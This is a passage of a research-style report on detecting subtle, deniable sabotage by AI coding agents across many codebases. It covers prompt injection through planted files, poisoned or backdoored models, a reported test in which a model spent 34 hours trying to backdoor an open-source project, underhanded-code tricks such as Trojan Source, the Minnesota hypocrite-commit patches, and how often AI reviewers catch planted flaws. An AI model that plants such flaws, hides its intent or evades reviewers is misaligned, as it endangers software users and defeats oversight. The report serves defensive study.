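# Detecting subtle coordinated changes introduced by AI coding assistants across many codebases

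## What a coordinated change is and what reviewers can see

An AI coding assistant is a tool that writes or edits software. The simplest ones finish the line a programmer is typing. The most capable, usually called agents, take a task in plain language and work on it alone for hours, editing files, running commands and testing the result. One company's model can power the assistants used in thousands of unrelated projects. This makes an unusual kind of sabotage conceivable, in which small edits across many projects would each pass for an honest mistake but together serve an undisclosed aim.

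AI coding assistants now write a large amount of code. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's Claude models accounted for more than 80% of the code merged into its own codebase as of May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025. Google's chief executive said in April that AI generated 75% of his company's new code, according to Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company's new code is AI-generated* (2026). Both companies build AI models, so neither is likely to be typical. In DX's *AI-generated merged code holds steady at ~30%*, developers at more than 500 organisations estimated in early 2026 that AI wrote an average of about 30% of their merged code, though a direct count might give a different figure. EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) points out that nobody has a good number for the industry as a whole.

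### From an edit to the programs that depend on it

Suppose a developer asks an assistant to speed up a slow login page, and the assistant changes twelve lines in two files. The developer can read the edit, but may not. The assistant's session log, if the tool keeps one, may also show the request, the files the assistant opened and the commands it ran, but few people other than the developer will see it. *Vibe Password Generation*, by the security firm Irregular, describes coding agents that put passwords generated by the model into software without the developer's knowledge, while more and more people build software without reading the code.

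The developer or the assistant then saves the work as a commit in the project's repository, which holds the code and the history of its changes. A commit records one change, with an author name, a date and a message. Anyone with access to the repository can see which lines changed, but not what the developer asked for, and they may be unable to tell that an assistant took part. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (Khosravani and Mockus, 2026) sorts agents by the traces they leave. Some commit under their own account, some add a line to the commit message, and others work under the developer's identity and leave almost no trace in the commits. *A year of AI disclosure in critical packages* (Nesbitt, 2026) looked for explicit markers in widely used open-source projects and found them in 5.32% of the commits from July 2026, a figure that excludes undeclared use.

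In most shared projects, the commit next becomes part of a pull request, a proposed change that the project's maintainers (the people with authority to accept changes) can discuss, accept or refuse. This is often the only time someone other than the author reads the code before it goes in. The reviewer sees the old lines beside the new ones, the author's explanation and the results of any automatic tests, but only for that one project. If the same weakness is going into four hundred other repositories that week, the pull request won't show it, and a reviewer who does catch the flaw will most likely ask for a correction without investigating further.

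After a change is accepted, the build turns the source code into the program that people run, and the release publishes it. Automated systems usually do both. Reviewers seldom check the output against the source they approved, and the two can differ, as they did in the 2024 backdoor in the compression tool xz Utils (a backdoor is a deliberately hidden way into a system or around its checks). An attacker can also compromise the release step without any help from a maintainer. SafeDep's *Mini Shai-Hulud Strikes Again* describes how, on 28 August 2026, an attacker abused a flaw in a project's own release process to publish ten malicious versions of its package, which had 671,000 downloads a month, under the package's genuine name.

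The programs that depend on the release come last in line. A package is a reusable piece of software that other developers build on, and those developers typically see only a name and a version number, perhaps with a digital signature. They could read the code, but they rarely have the time. *AI Coding Tools Now a Prime Target for Threat Actors, Google Warns* (Coker, 2026) reports that Google's threat researchers think AI-assisted development has probably reduced scrutiny of third-party packages further by speeding everything up. A supply-chain attack reaches its victims through software or tools they already trust, and the trust at this final step makes such attacks worth the effort.

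Almost everyone who handles a change sees only one project. The exceptions are the company that runs the model, the platform that hosts the repositories, and researchers who download public code in bulk. The model company may have the request and the assistant's intermediate work, but often won't know whether the edit survived review. The host and the researchers have the commits, but usually not the conversations that produced them.

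### Four features, and the cases that come near

In this report, a coordinated change is a set of edits that an AI assistant makes across many codebases to serve one undisclosed objective. Each edit is small and deniable, meaning that a fair-minded reviewer who found the flaw would accept carelessness as the explanation.

No case on the public record as of early December 2026 combines all four, though several have two or three. In February 2026 the account hackerbot-claw, which Cohen (2026) calls autonomous or semi-autonomous in *Hackerbot-Claw*, attacked six major open-source projects through 14 pull requests and got its own code to run in at least three repositories. The attack had AI involvement, breadth and malice, but it was not deniable. The same month, an agent named Kai Gritun opened 103 pull requests across 95 repositories within two weeks of creating its account. Maintainers merged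 some of them, and the agent then cited the merged work in emails asking for paid jobs, according to TechNadu's *AI Agent Targets OSS Maintainers with Autonomous Pull Requests, Bypassing Human Detection*. Its apparent aim was reputation and money, and there was no sign of a planted flaw.

A campaign that began in late March 2026 is a subtler example. It opened with more than twenty pull requests that only added a name to lists developers browse when choosing tools, then moved on to small fixes in several blockchain projects. wshoffner.dev's *Anatomy of a GitHub Actions Supply Chain Attack Targeting MCP Repos* treats these as early phases of a single operation that later turned to attack. It is unclear whether an AI wrote any of it.

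Broad, coordinated changes are not necessarily malicious. Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) reports that in the first week of a joint project with OpenAI, the security firm's engineers used AI models to find bugs in open-source software and sent 64 pull requests and 51 issue reports to 19 projects. From the traffic alone, this looks more like a campaign than most real attacks do, but everyone knew who was doing it and why.

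The lack of a known case offers some reassurance, but not much. If an edit is deniable and nobody compares it with related edits in other projects, nobody will write an incident report about it. The cases that become public are mostly the clumsy ones, or ones where somebody happened to be watching closely.

### Where a hidden objective could come from

Where the aim enters determines how far it spreads and where an investigator would find evidence of it.

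A coordinated change could enter during training. An attacker who slips chosen examples into the data can teach a model to behave normally except when a particular trigger (a word or circumstance in the input) appears. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) explains why this is hard to catch. Such a model acts normally under almost all conditions, so ordinary testing is unlikely to reveal the behaviour, and in earlier experiments at Anthropic a range of safety-training methods failed to remove it. The concern predates agents. *Prompt Injection Attacks on Agentic Coding Assistants* (2026), a survey, credits early work by Schuster and colleagues and by Pearce and colleagues with showing that code-completion models can be poisoned and often write insecure code even when they haven't been. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026) warns that poisoned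 datasets and poisoned checkpoints, which are saved copies of a model, can lead to an attacker's code running on a victim's machine. This entry point has the widest reach because tampering with a model affects everyone who uses it.

A sound model can also run inside a tampered tool. Assistants load plugins and other add-ons, and *Cybercriminals Plant Malicious AI Agents in Open Source Tools* (Palmer, 2026) reports that the security company ESET has seen a big rise in suspicious and malicious ones. Reviewing add-ons helps only if users get the reviewed version. In September 2026 researchers disclosed that four major agents did not guarantee this. The agents requested a plugin by the identifier of its approved version but never checked that the code they received was that version, according to *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector* (Trent, 2026).

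The problem may also lie in what the assistant reads, even if the model and the tool are both fine. Instructions from the developer and text from a downloaded file reach the model in one stream, and current assistants cannot reliably tell them apart. *How Agentic AI Coding Assistants Become the Attacker's Shell* (2026) cites research in which three lines of hidden text in an imported file made an agent leak a developer's login keys. Expert Insights' *Worm Hijacked Dozens of Microsoft's GitHub Repos to Steal Credentials* reported that in June 2026 a self-spreading program called Miasma got into dozens of Microsoft's repositories and left files that act when an AI coding tool opens the project. Planted text at least stays where an investigator can find it, unless someone deletes it.

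Nobody needs to tamper with a model or agent if the person in charge of it has the secret aim. The company that develops a model could train a preference into it, and whoever operates an agent can give it an order that outsiders never see. The maintainers who received Kai Gritun's pull requests couldn't see the instructions behind them, so they had to judge the code alone.

The remaining possibility is that no human wanted the result. A model with an ordinary assignment may choose concealed and harmful means of completing it. The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026) describes such a case, in which the model spent 34 hours on the attempt. In such cases, the evidence would be in the agent's own record of its work. One such run involves one project, and it becomes a coordination problem only if other copies of the model would do the same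 on similar assignments.

### Coordination without a meeting

That condition is quite plausible because copies of a model have the same learned numbers, so they tend to produce similar output when given similar requests, even without any contact between them. Statisticians would call the shared numbers a common cause.

Passwords give the clearest example of separate runs of a model producing the same output without communicating. A good password generator picks every character at random, so two runs should never produce the same password. VPNCentral's *LLM-Generated Passwords Show Predictability, Repetition, and Low Entropy Flaws* reports that when Irregular tested leading models, Claude Opus 4.6 produced the same password in 18 of 50 separate runs. If that rate of 36% held across a thousand projects, about 360 of them would share a password, even if their developers had never heard of each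 other. Nobody designed this repetition, but a model that had learned to weaken one particular kind of check would spread the weakness in the same way, with no messages for an investigator to intercept.

Agents can also coordinate by communicating. They may write to a shared file or message board, or one agent may hand work to others. In an experiment that Anthropic published in April 2026, Claude-powered agents worked on an AI safety problem for 800 cumulative hours and shared findings with agents working in parallel. This coordination was open and intended, but it shows that agents can divide a long task among themselves. Agents that divide a task can make edits that don't resemble one another. In that case, a search for repeated flaws would find nothing, although the agents' messages might survive in logs.

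### The honest explanation

Common cause has an awkward consequence for anyone hunting sabotage, which is that a widely used model's honest mistakes are coordinated too.

On 14 January 2026 the security researcher Charlie Eriksen registered a software package called react-codeshift. No such package had existed before, but 237 repositories already contained instructions for AI agents to install it, and some agents were trying. Eriksen, in *Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands*, traced the spread to skill files, which are written instructions for agents that people had copied and translated without checking. The name first appeared in one commit containing 47 model-written skills, according to Aikido's *Slopsquatting AI package hallucination attacks*, and seems to combine the names of two real packages, jscodeshift and react-codemod. The case had three of the four features of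 a coordinated change: an AI wrote the error, each instance was small and excusable, and it appeared in hundreds of codebases. It lacked a hidden objective, but a stranger who registered the name before Eriksen could have added one afterwards.

A shared error does not necessarily point to a shared model. *HalluSquatting Turns AI Hallucinations Into a Deterministic Supply Chain Attack* (Callahan, 2026) summarises research showing that different models invent the same non-existent package names with up to 85% consistency. Ordinary flaws are also common. *AI-generated code security has stalled at 56%* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the security company Veracode tracked more than 100 models for a year and found that their code passed its security tests only 56% of the time. A deliberate flaw of a common type would therefore be one among many similar accidental flaws.

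It helps to write the inference out. The odds of sabotage against honest error, after some piece of evidence, are the earlier odds multiplied by

P(evidence | sabotage) / P(evidence | honest error).

If a popular model's ordinary errors would have put the same flaw into 200 repositories anyway, finding it there is about as likely without coordination as with it. Repetition alone is therefore very weak evidence of coordination. Selectivity is stronger evidence. Suppose the flaw appeared mainly in code for one country's power companies, or only when the request contained a certain word. Ordinary error would seldom produce that pattern, so the pattern would be much more likely with coordination than without it. It still wouldn't be proof, since those projects might share some unusual technical feature that causes the model to make the error. And an attacker willing to have the flaw appear everywhere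 would leave no such pattern.

### Review, provenance and statistical auditing

Review means reading the change and judging it, and it is the only approach that deals directly with what the code does. It is limited by reviewers' attention. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied 718 firms and found that after firms adopted AI agents, reviews took longer and drew more comments, and a larger share of changes needed revision. AI can do some of the reading. Anthropic estimates that automated review by Claude would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its claude.ai service. However, those bugs were unintentional and in code that Anthropic's engineers wrote. A flaw designed to get past a reviewer is harder to catch, and harder still if the reviewer is a copy of the model that wrote it.

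Provenance is a checkable record of who or what made a piece of software, from which source and by which steps. It supports attribution, which means establishing which person, tool or model wrote a given change. Without attribution, reviewers can't tell whether the same flaw in fifty projects has one author or fifty. But provenance doesn't guarantee that the software is safe. NSFOCUS's *AI Security Incident Case* describes how the attackers behind Miasma poisoned 32 packages on 1 June 2026. They had hijacked the publishing system's credentials, so the malicious versions carried supply-chain integrity signatures. These signatures correctly tied the packages to the official publishing process, but that didn't protect the people who installed them.

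Statistical auditing compares large numbers of changes to find patterns that no single reader could see. The password research is one example. GitGuardian's *The bot fingerprint detecting LLM passwords* extended Irregular's tests to 40 models from 11 providers to find out whether a password's statistical quirks can identify the model that wrote it. GitGuardian then scanned 34 million passwords on GitHub, the code-hosting platform, and judged about 28,000 of them likely to be model-written, according to NHIMG's *LLM generated passwords are predictable and now detectable in the wild*. Sabotage would be much harder to detect because of its low base rate, meaning the small share of changes that contain it. Suppose 100 changes in a million are sabotage, and a test catches 90 of them but wrongly flags 1% of the harmless changes. It would flag about 10,000 harmless changes along with the 90 real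 ones. Reviewers would have to read all of the flagged changes, more than 99% of which would be false alarms.

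## The Underhanded C Contest and flaws written to pass as mistakes

Deniable flaws are hard to study in real software because nobody can be sure which mistakes were deliberate. Programming contests avoid this problem by asking people to write such flaws on purpose and then explain them. In 2004 Daniel Horn ran the Obfuscated V Contest, in which entrants wrote short programs that appeared to count votes correctly but miscounted them. Some failed only on election day, so testing on any other day would not reveal the flaw. The Underhanded C Contest's *FAQ* names Horn's contest as the inspiration for the Underhanded C Contest. Scott Craver, an information-security professor at Binghamton University, started it in 2005 and ran it until 2009, then again from 2013 to 2015.

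Underhanded code looks innocent to a reviewer but does something harmful. C suits it well because programmers control memory directly, which gives them many ways to make a serious mistake.

### Why an excuse earned points

Each contest set a simple task and a covert one. In 2014, according to the encyclopedia article *Underhanded C Contest*, entrants wrote surveillance software for a social network, and the software had to secretly alert the person being watched. It also had to do its official job properly, since constant failures would show up in testing.

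The Underhanded C Contest's *This Year* (2015) sets out the scoring for the last contest. Programs earned more points if they were short and readable, and if their flaws still looked innocent under syntax colouring, which editing software uses to distinguish parts of a program. A flaw that relied on a reader mistaking one letter for another counted as much as one that exploited an obscure property of the hardware. Entrants put their explanations in a separate file so that the judges could first read the code without knowing how the trick worked.

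Flaws also earned more points if, once found, they were "plausibly deniable as an innocent programming error". The rules don't include a reason, but deniability would clearly help a real attacker. Concealment stops protecting an attacker once someone finds the flaw, but a good excuse can let them keep the access and reputation they need to try again. The excuse matters even more to someone with flaws in hundreds of projects, because one discovery that looked deliberate could prompt a search of all the others.

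### The fake warhead

The 2015 task concerned two fictional countries that had agreed to destroy nuclear warheads under inspection. The inspectors needed to confirm that each warhead contained real fissile material, such as plutonium, but showing them the full scan would have revealed secrets about the warhead's design. The countries therefore wanted a program that compared the scan with a trusted reference and output only yes or no. Entrants had to write the comparison code so that it worked reliably in general but accepted a fake under certain unusual conditions that the warhead's owner could arrange. Craver designed the task with the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit that works to reduce the danger from weapons of mass destruction.

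*Results of the 2015 Underhanded C Contest* (Craver, 2016) reports more than 40 entries. About a third used the same kind of flaw, in which a calculation has no defined result and the program treats the outcome as a match. Most of these missed the shortlist, partly because experienced C programmers are wary of calculations that can fail this way. Although the entrants were competing, many arrived at the same trick because they had the same task and the same language. People, like copies of a model, can therefore produce similar flaws through a common cause.

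The judges also considered whether a country could realistically set off each flaw. Some flaws responded to the object in the scanner, while others responded to the computer's environment, such as its clock. Craver preferred the first kind because it required no tampering with the computer. But inspection experts told him they couldn't completely rule out tampering, since the host country might have physical custody of the machine.

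The winner, Linus Åkesson, wrote a program of just over 60 lines. Two of its files disagreed about the format of the numbers passing between them, so one part misread the scan. The rest was a standard implementation of a standard method, and Craver found nothing in it that looked even slightly suspicious. A reviewer could have read either file alone and approved it. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *“Underhanded C” Contest Highlights Challenges For Nuclear Arms Control Verification Technologies* noted that no standards existed for writing or reviewing code for arms control verification.

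The contest shows that skilled people can write such code, but it doesn't measure how often a reviewer would miss it. The judges knew every program contained a trick, and they could read the author's explanation if they failed to find it. A reviewer at work usually assumes colleagues mean well and would probably miss more. The entries also included no honest programs, so the contest provides no false alarm rate, the share of harmless programs the judges would have flagged.

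It is less clear whether the short length of contest programs made flaws easier or harder to hide. A working project has far more code to hide a flaw in, but it also has tests, a history and other people who know how it should behave. Contest entrants also wrote their whole program from scratch, whereas a coding assistant often has to fit its edit into code that somebody else wrote and understands.

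### What ordinary checks would have caught

The contest's website published only the winners, the runners-up and a few others, so these entries are a poor sample for measuring defences. For *Initial Analysis of Underhanded Source Code*, Wheeler (2020) asked for the complete set but had not received it by the time he wrote, so he studied Horn's vote-counting contest, which had published every entry that its judges scored. Wheeler, who was working for the Institute for Defense Analyses, a nonprofit that studies security questions for the US government, had written two of those entries himself. He excluded one program because it contained no attack, leaving 40.

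He had the organisers' notes on how each trick worked and still found some hard to locate. In four cases the notes were wrong or incomplete, or the published program didn't contain the attack they described. These programs were short and known to be malicious, so his difficulty is discouraging for reviewers who have to check longer code without knowing whether it is malicious.

Wheeler found that 25 of the 40 entries used one of five kinds of flaw. Nine misused macros, which are shorthand that the compiler replaces with other text before translating the code into a form the computer can run. Seven relied on characters that look alike, such as the letter l and the digit 1. Five read or wrote outside the memory set aside for them, and two hid working code in what looked like a comment, a note the computer is supposed to ignore. The remaining two confused the symbol that sets a value with the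 one that compares two values. An attacker used the same one-character difference in 2003 in a failed attempt to subvert the Linux operating system.

Honest programmers make many of these mistakes too, so tools designed to catch accidental mistakes should also catch some deliberate ones. Wheeler assessed five simple countermeasures.

| Countermeasure | Entries exposed, out of 40 |
|---|---|
| Compiler warnings, with many optional ones switched on | 15 |
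| Strict limits on the use of macros | 9 |
| A ban on easily confused letters in names | 8 |
| A tool that watches for memory errors while the program runs | 5 |
| Syntax colouring, with a rule against resuming code after a comment on the same line | 2 |

Several entries would have been caught by more than one countermeasure, and the five together would have caught 30, or 75%. A compiler warning should have caught one more, but it had a bug, which Wheeler reported. He judged that six of the other nine looked odd enough to make a human reviewer suspicious. He thought additional automatic checks could catch the remaining three, including one whose flaw was a condition that checked for the same letter twice.

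The 75% figure is encouraging for measures that take so little effort, but it probably overstates how well they work. Wheeler acknowledges that he chose the countermeasures after studying the entries. He ran the compiler on every program, but for the memory tool he relied on his knowledge of how it works. He also didn't try the countermeasures on honest code. The compiler produced many warnings about unrelated mistakes in the contest programs, which Wheeler didn't count as successes because a developer could fix them all and leave the trick in place. A reviewer who doesn't know where the trick is has to work through all the warnings.

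The 2004 entrants also had little reason to prepare for these particular checks. A real attacker might prepare for them, so Wheeler suggests that organisations keep the details of some countermeasures private. Rules about C would not help with flaws in a program's underlying method. Many winners of a separate contest for underhanded cryptography exploited highly technical weaknesses of that sort, and Wheeler concludes that specialists need to review such code in depth.

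### Trojan Source

The contest programs all displayed the code that the compiler would read. In 2021 Nicholas Boucher and Ross Anderson described an attack, which they called Trojan Source, that makes the displayed code differ from what the compiler reads. Most software stores text in Unicode, a standard that covers nearly all the world's writing systems. Because Arabic and Hebrew run right to left, Unicode includes invisible characters that change the direction of text. An attacker can use them to display a line of code in a different order from the one the compiler reads. A reviewer could read every word and still approve a program different from the one on the screen. Schneier's *Hiding Vulnerabilities in Source Code* quotes Anderson's announcement that the attack worked in C, C++, C#, JavaScript, Java, Rust, Go and Python.

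Boucher and Anderson proposed defences in compilers, editors and repositories, according to the abstract reprinted in PVS-Studio's *Trojan Source* (2022). By 1 November 2021 the developers of GCC, a widely used family of compilers, were discussing a warning. Jelinek (2021) pointed out there that the problem affected several languages GCC handles, and that someone had raised it with Go's developers a few years earlier. GitHub began showing a notice above files containing the direction-changing characters, but at first it didn't appear on some of the researchers' own examples, including one that used look-alike letters.

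Russ Cox, a leading developer of Go, did not think compilers needed to change. According to Kaspersky's *Invisible implants in source code*, he considered the news reports overdramatic and thought careful checking of the code was enough. Such checking does work if it is automated, because software can find a known character even when it is invisible.

As a form of deniable sabotage, Trojan Source is an easier problem than Åkesson's mismatched number format. The bidirectional control characters it uses are very hard for people to see, but a simple search finds them, and legitimate code seldom needs them outside text in a right-to-left language. Anyone caught using them to change what a program does would also struggle to call it a mistake. Åkesson's mismatch has no single character to search for, and a tired programmer could easily have introduced it by accident.

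Attackers have since used invisible characters in real campaigns. *From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture* (2026) includes Trojan Source among the threats to coding agents, because a person who approves an agent's command may be approving something other than the command shown on the screen.

### Language models as reviewers

A language model can analyze what a change does in the context of the surrounding code, so it might catch flaws that no fixed rule describes. The old contest entries would make a poor test of this because the programs and their explanations have been on the web for years, and current models were probably trained on them. Researchers have built new tests instead.

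The most direct of these, *PRWeaver* (Wang, Cheng and Xie, 2026), planted 208 working attacks in ten real projects and found that six combinations of reviewing tool and model caught 50–60% of them when reviewing each pull request separately. A saboteur who expected to get away with 40% of attempts might well accept those odds, especially if each failure looked like a mistake.

A reviewer may reject a harmful change for the wrong reason. *From Verdict to Diagnosis* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested for this with 89 pull requests that contained or left open a security flaw and 50 harmless ones. In one case, the software accepted an identifier from a user without checking that it belonged to the user's own project, which gave access to other people's projects. An AI reviewer blocked the change but complained about how the software displayed secrets, so a developer who fixed only that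 would have left the flaw in place.

On 12 previously unknown flaws in real projects, the commercial reviewer CodeRabbit blocked ten of the pull requests but correctly identified and supported the flaw in only four. PRGuard, the researchers' own system, also blocked ten and was right about all ten. This comparison is biased towards PRGuard, which had originally found those 12 flaws. However, in a separate set of 14 pull requests where the flaw was a missing check, the two systems each blocked nine, and PRGuard identified three times as many of the flaws. Missing checks are also especially easy to pass off as mistakes, because a developer can simply say they forgot.

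Detection rates can depend more on the programming language than on the model. *HoF-Bench* (2026) tested ten models, none of them at the frontier, on real flaws that were presumably honest mistakes. Given context about the code, each model found between 71% and 100% of the flaws in JavaScript projects. In C, the median model found 31%. A catch rate measured on web software is therefore a poor guide to the rate for operating systems and network tools written in C.

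False alarms are a problem here as well. *Research Sabotage in ML Codebases* introduces a benchmark of nine machine-learning research projects with sabotaged versions. It reports that Gemini 3.1 flagged nearly everything as suspicious, often with more than 90% confidence, despite instructions to be more cautious. Quesma's *Introducing BinaryAudit* reports similar trouble with compiled programs, where the source code is unavailable. Most models in that test raised many false alarms, and the best one, Claude Opus 4.6, found fairly obvious backdoors 49% of the time. Newer models would probably score higher on both tests.

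### From a flaw to an intention

None of these tests measures whether a model can tell sabotage from carelessness. Most of the harmful pull requests used by Chen and colleagues are real security fixes that were incomplete or that the researchers partly undid, so the code contains little evidence of anyone's motive. The researchers assume that a reviewer can't infer the author's intent and should trust nothing the author supplies, including comments and tests. This is sensible for deciding whether to accept a change, but it doesn't help an investigator who has found the same flaw in fifty projects and wants to know if somebody put it there on purpose.

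An innocent flaw can look deliberate. Around 2006, developers at Debian, which distributes a version of Linux, deleted a couple of lines from their copy of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. The deletion badly weakened the random numbers on which encryption keys depend. Someone who saw only the change could reasonably have suspected a spy, but *Open-Source Security* explains that the developers deleted the lines because code-analysis software had flagged them. Anybody could check this by running the software on the original code. Craver's contest poses the reverse problem of deliberate flaws written to pass as mistakes. His FAQ says only that some real bugs with malicious uses "may have been committed on purpose".

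The conditions that trigger a flaw can also be evidence that it was deliberate. The contest rewarded flaws that one party could easily trigger but that were almost never triggered by accident. This makes a flaw useful to an attacker but harder to pass off as a mistake, because honest errors have no particular tendency to show up only under conditions that one interested party controls.

Investigators can also ask who benefits, though one flaw is weak evidence because most errors help somebody. Suppose an honest counting error is equally likely to favour either of two candidates, while a saboteur always favours candidate A. One error in A's favour only doubles the odds of sabotage. Ten independent errors, all in A's favour, multiply the odds by 2¹⁰, or 1,024. If the odds started at 1 to 10,000, they would now be about 1 to 10, which is high enough to justify an investigation but too low to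 accuse anyone.

That calculation treats the errors as independent, which is reasonable for ten programmers who have never met. If one coding assistant wrote all ten programs, a single bad coding pattern learned in training could explain every error, and the odds might only double.

A programmer's explanation of a flaw can also help show whether it was deliberate. Someone who made an honest mistake can often point to a record from before anyone complained, such as an earlier draft or a bug report, and a false explanation may conflict with those records. An AI assistant generates its explanation only when asked, and that explanation may be wrong even if the flaw was accidental. The log of what the assistant read and did while writing the code is better evidence.

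Unlike with a human suspect, investigators who still have access to the same model can give it the original request hundreds of times. They can then repeat the test with one detail changed, such as the customer's name or country, and compare how often the flaw appears.

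## Deliberately flawed Linux patches and what code review catches

The judges of the Underhanded C Contest knew that every entry contained a trick. In August 2020, Qiushi Wu and Kangjie Lu of the University of Minnesota tested hidden flaws on reviewers who had no such warning. They chose the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, which manages a computer's memory and hardware. Kernel contributors email each patch, or proposed change, to a public mailing list, and maintainers reply with questions, objections or approval.

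### Three flawed patches

Wu and Lu studied whether someone could slip a security flaw into an open-source project inside a small, useful repair. In *Clarifications on the "hypocrite commit" work (FAQ)* (2020), they describe what they call an immature vulnerability, a weakness that is harmless because one of its conditions is missing. A patch for a minor bug can supply that condition. The reviewer then sees a few lines that repair a real problem, while the code that makes them dangerous is elsewhere and may not appear in the patch.

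Wu and Lu first studied 138 earlier patches by other people that had introduced bugs, to learn why such patches are hard to catch. They then used a static-analysis tool, which examines code without running it, to find three immature vulnerabilities in the kernel and three minor bugs to go with them. For each bug they wrote a flawed repair of fewer than five lines, plus a correct one to hand over later. They sent the flawed repairs under false names. If a maintainer replied that a patch looked good, Wu and Lu would immediately point out the flaw and ask the maintainer not to apply it.

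Accounts of what happened next differ slightly. Wu and Lu say that in all three cases the maintainers confirmed they would not go ahead with the flawed patch, which suggests the researchers had to step in each time. The IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, the conference that had accepted their paper, later did its own check and counted five patches from two Gmail addresses (IEEE S&P, 2021). One was unrelated and had been sent from a false account by accident. Another was valid and went into the kernel. The other three had real bugs, and the developers accepted none of them, though not always because of the bugs. A reviewer who rejects a patch for some other reason keeps the flaw out without noticing it, much like the AI reviewer that blocked a dangerous pull request but objected to how the software displayed secrets.

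Greg Kroah-Hartman, who oversees the kernel's stable releases, explains in *"Revert and fix properly" patch series based on umn.edu re-review* (2021) that the researchers had meant the one valid patch of the five to be faulty. They had misunderstood how that kind of driver works, so the patch was correct. Wu and Lu's account from December 2020 describes only three patches and leaves this one out. If they still believed it was faulty when the maintainers accepted it, their safeguard failed, and only their misunderstanding of the driver kept a deliberate bug out of Linux.

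The conference's programme committee concluded that the experiments gave no convincing evidence for the paper's main claims. Three patches could hardly have provided such evidence. If reviewers accept flawed patches of this kind at a rate p, the chance that they accept none of three is (1 − p)³, which stays above 5% until p reaches about 63%. The result is therefore compatible with nearly perfect review and with review that lets more than half of such flaws through.

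### Consent and deception

Wu and Lu posted the paper's abstract on Twitter in November 2020, and other researchers objected almost at once. Sarah Jamie Lewis and several colleagues sent the conference's chairs a letter, *Ethics concerns about paper accepted for publication* (2020), complaining that the work had experimented on open-source developers. Wu and Lu replied that they had studied a process, not the people in it. Their university's ethics board agreed that the work was not human research, but they had asked the board only after running the experiment. They also admitted that they had wasted maintainers' time. One reviewer had tried to mentor the person behind a false account, according to a reader's comment under LWN's *The TAB report on the UMN affair* (2021).

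The conference's reviewers had ranked the paper in the top 5% of submissions, and the conference kept it at first. In April 2021 the whole programme committee reconsidered the paper and found that the ethics board had received too little detail. It also judged that the work broke the principles of the Menlo Report, a US guide to ethical research on computing. Its concerns included the deception, the failure to debrief the people involved and the risk of putting bugs into critical software. The committee suggested that researchers could have learned at least as much, with far less risk, from a controlled experiment on a simulated project.

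I doubt that a simulation fully solves the problem, because people who know they are in a code review study will probably read more carefully than usual.

The researchers gave a similar reason for their secrecy in the University of Minnesota's *An open letter to the Linux community* (2021), writing that maintainers who knew about the study would have been looking out for the patches. One LWN reader compared the experiment to the fake phishing emails that companies send to their own staff, and another replied that somebody senior has authorised those. As a compromise, project leaders could approve a test of code review without telling individual reviewers which patches belong to it. Testing AI reviewers with planted flaws is much easier than testing people, because a language model's consent isn't needed.

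### A ban prompted by a different project

The paper led to the ban only indirectly. On 6 April 2021 Aditya Pakki, another member of Lu's group, sent the kernel developers a patch for NFS, a system for sharing files over a network. Two NFS developers questioned or rejected it within two days. Edge (2021) recounts in *Intentionally buggy commits for fame—and papers* how Kroah-Hartman then accused the group of submitting patches it knew to be invalid. He told maintainers to reject anything from a university address by default, unless the sender could prove it was a real fix. He also proposed to undo 190 of the university's earlier commits, and listed 68 more that needed a closer look.

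Pakki said his patches came from a new static-analysis tool that wasn't very good yet. Kroah-Hartman didn't believe him. Another developer, Leon Romanovsky, had looked at four of Pakki's accepted patches and said three added security holes. But on 22 April the Linux Foundation's Technical Advisory Board said the recent patches appeared to be in good faith, according to an LWN update quoted in *Linux Stops Reverting Most University of Minnesota Patches, Admits Good Faith*.

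Pakki's patches could have come from either a poor tool or a saboteur, so they were weak evidence of sabotage. Ordinary bad work looked malicious to the developers because their opinion of the sender had changed. After one proven case of sabotage by an AI coding assistant, its ordinary mistakes could easily look malicious too.

The ban also targeted the wrong addresses. *Revertion of all of the umn.edu commits* (Ts'o, 2021) quotes the developer Doug Ledford, who called the 190 commits collateral damage and pointed out that the malicious patches had come from other accounts, which did not carry the university's name as the honest patches did.

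Wu and Lu withdrew their paper on 26 April, before the programme committee could vote on whether to retract it. In their withdrawal letter, they said that they did not want to benefit from an improperly conducted study or have others copy its method, and that they should have sought community leaders' approval first (Wu and Lu, 2021).

### Re-reading 435 commits

Meanwhile, developers re-examined everything they could trace to the university. The board published the results on 5 May, and Tom's Hardware's *Linux Foundation Issues Frosty Final Judgment in UMN Scandal* reproduces the totals.

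| Finding | Commits |
|---|---|
| Correct | 349 |
| Incorrect and in need of repair | 39 |
| Already repaired by a later commit | 25 |
| No longer relevant | 12 |
| Older than the research group | 9 |
| Removed at the author's request | 1 |
| Total | 435 |

About 80% of the commits were correct, and 64, or 15%, had needed fixing. In April, Kroah-Hartman had noticed that other developers had already reverted or fixed some of the university's commits, and called this "proof that these submissions were almost universally wrong".

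It is hard to say whether 15% is a bad record, because nobody re-read 435 commits from another contributor with the same suspicion. Kernel code is difficult, and a similar search through a respected company's commits would also turn up mistakes. Anyone who re-examines a suspect coding assistant's output will need a comparison group, ideally with reviewers who don't know which changes came from that assistant.

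The faults do not appear to have been deliberate. Kees Cook, a member of the board, separated the test patches from the "unintentionally flawed" ones in *Re: Report on University of Minnesota Breach-of-Trust Incident* (2021). The University of Minnesota said in its *Statement from Computer Science & Engineering confirming Linux Technical Advisory Board findings* (2021) that only four patches, all from August 2020, belonged to the experiment, and that the group had sent all its other patches in good faith.

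This conclusion rests partly on the group's word. Most of the commits did address real, if obscure, problems, as you would expect from an honest bug-finding project, but a saboteur's commits would also do this if they followed Wu and Lu's design. The kernel developer Viro (2021), commenting on *An update on the UMN affair*, challenged another reader to show that malicious intent leaves any recognisable features in a patch. One commit from the re-review supports his doubt. It was meant to fix a memory leak, but Cook found that it had apparently made a more dangerous memory error easier to trigger. This is very close to what a hypocrite commit does, yet Cook described it as an accident.

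The board had also missed one of the group's email addresses, a Gmail account from which a visiting student had sent four patches. The board learned of the address from the university, and only because the group was cooperating. Maintainers had accepted none of the four patches, so no commit was missing from the 435.

### What the re-review cost

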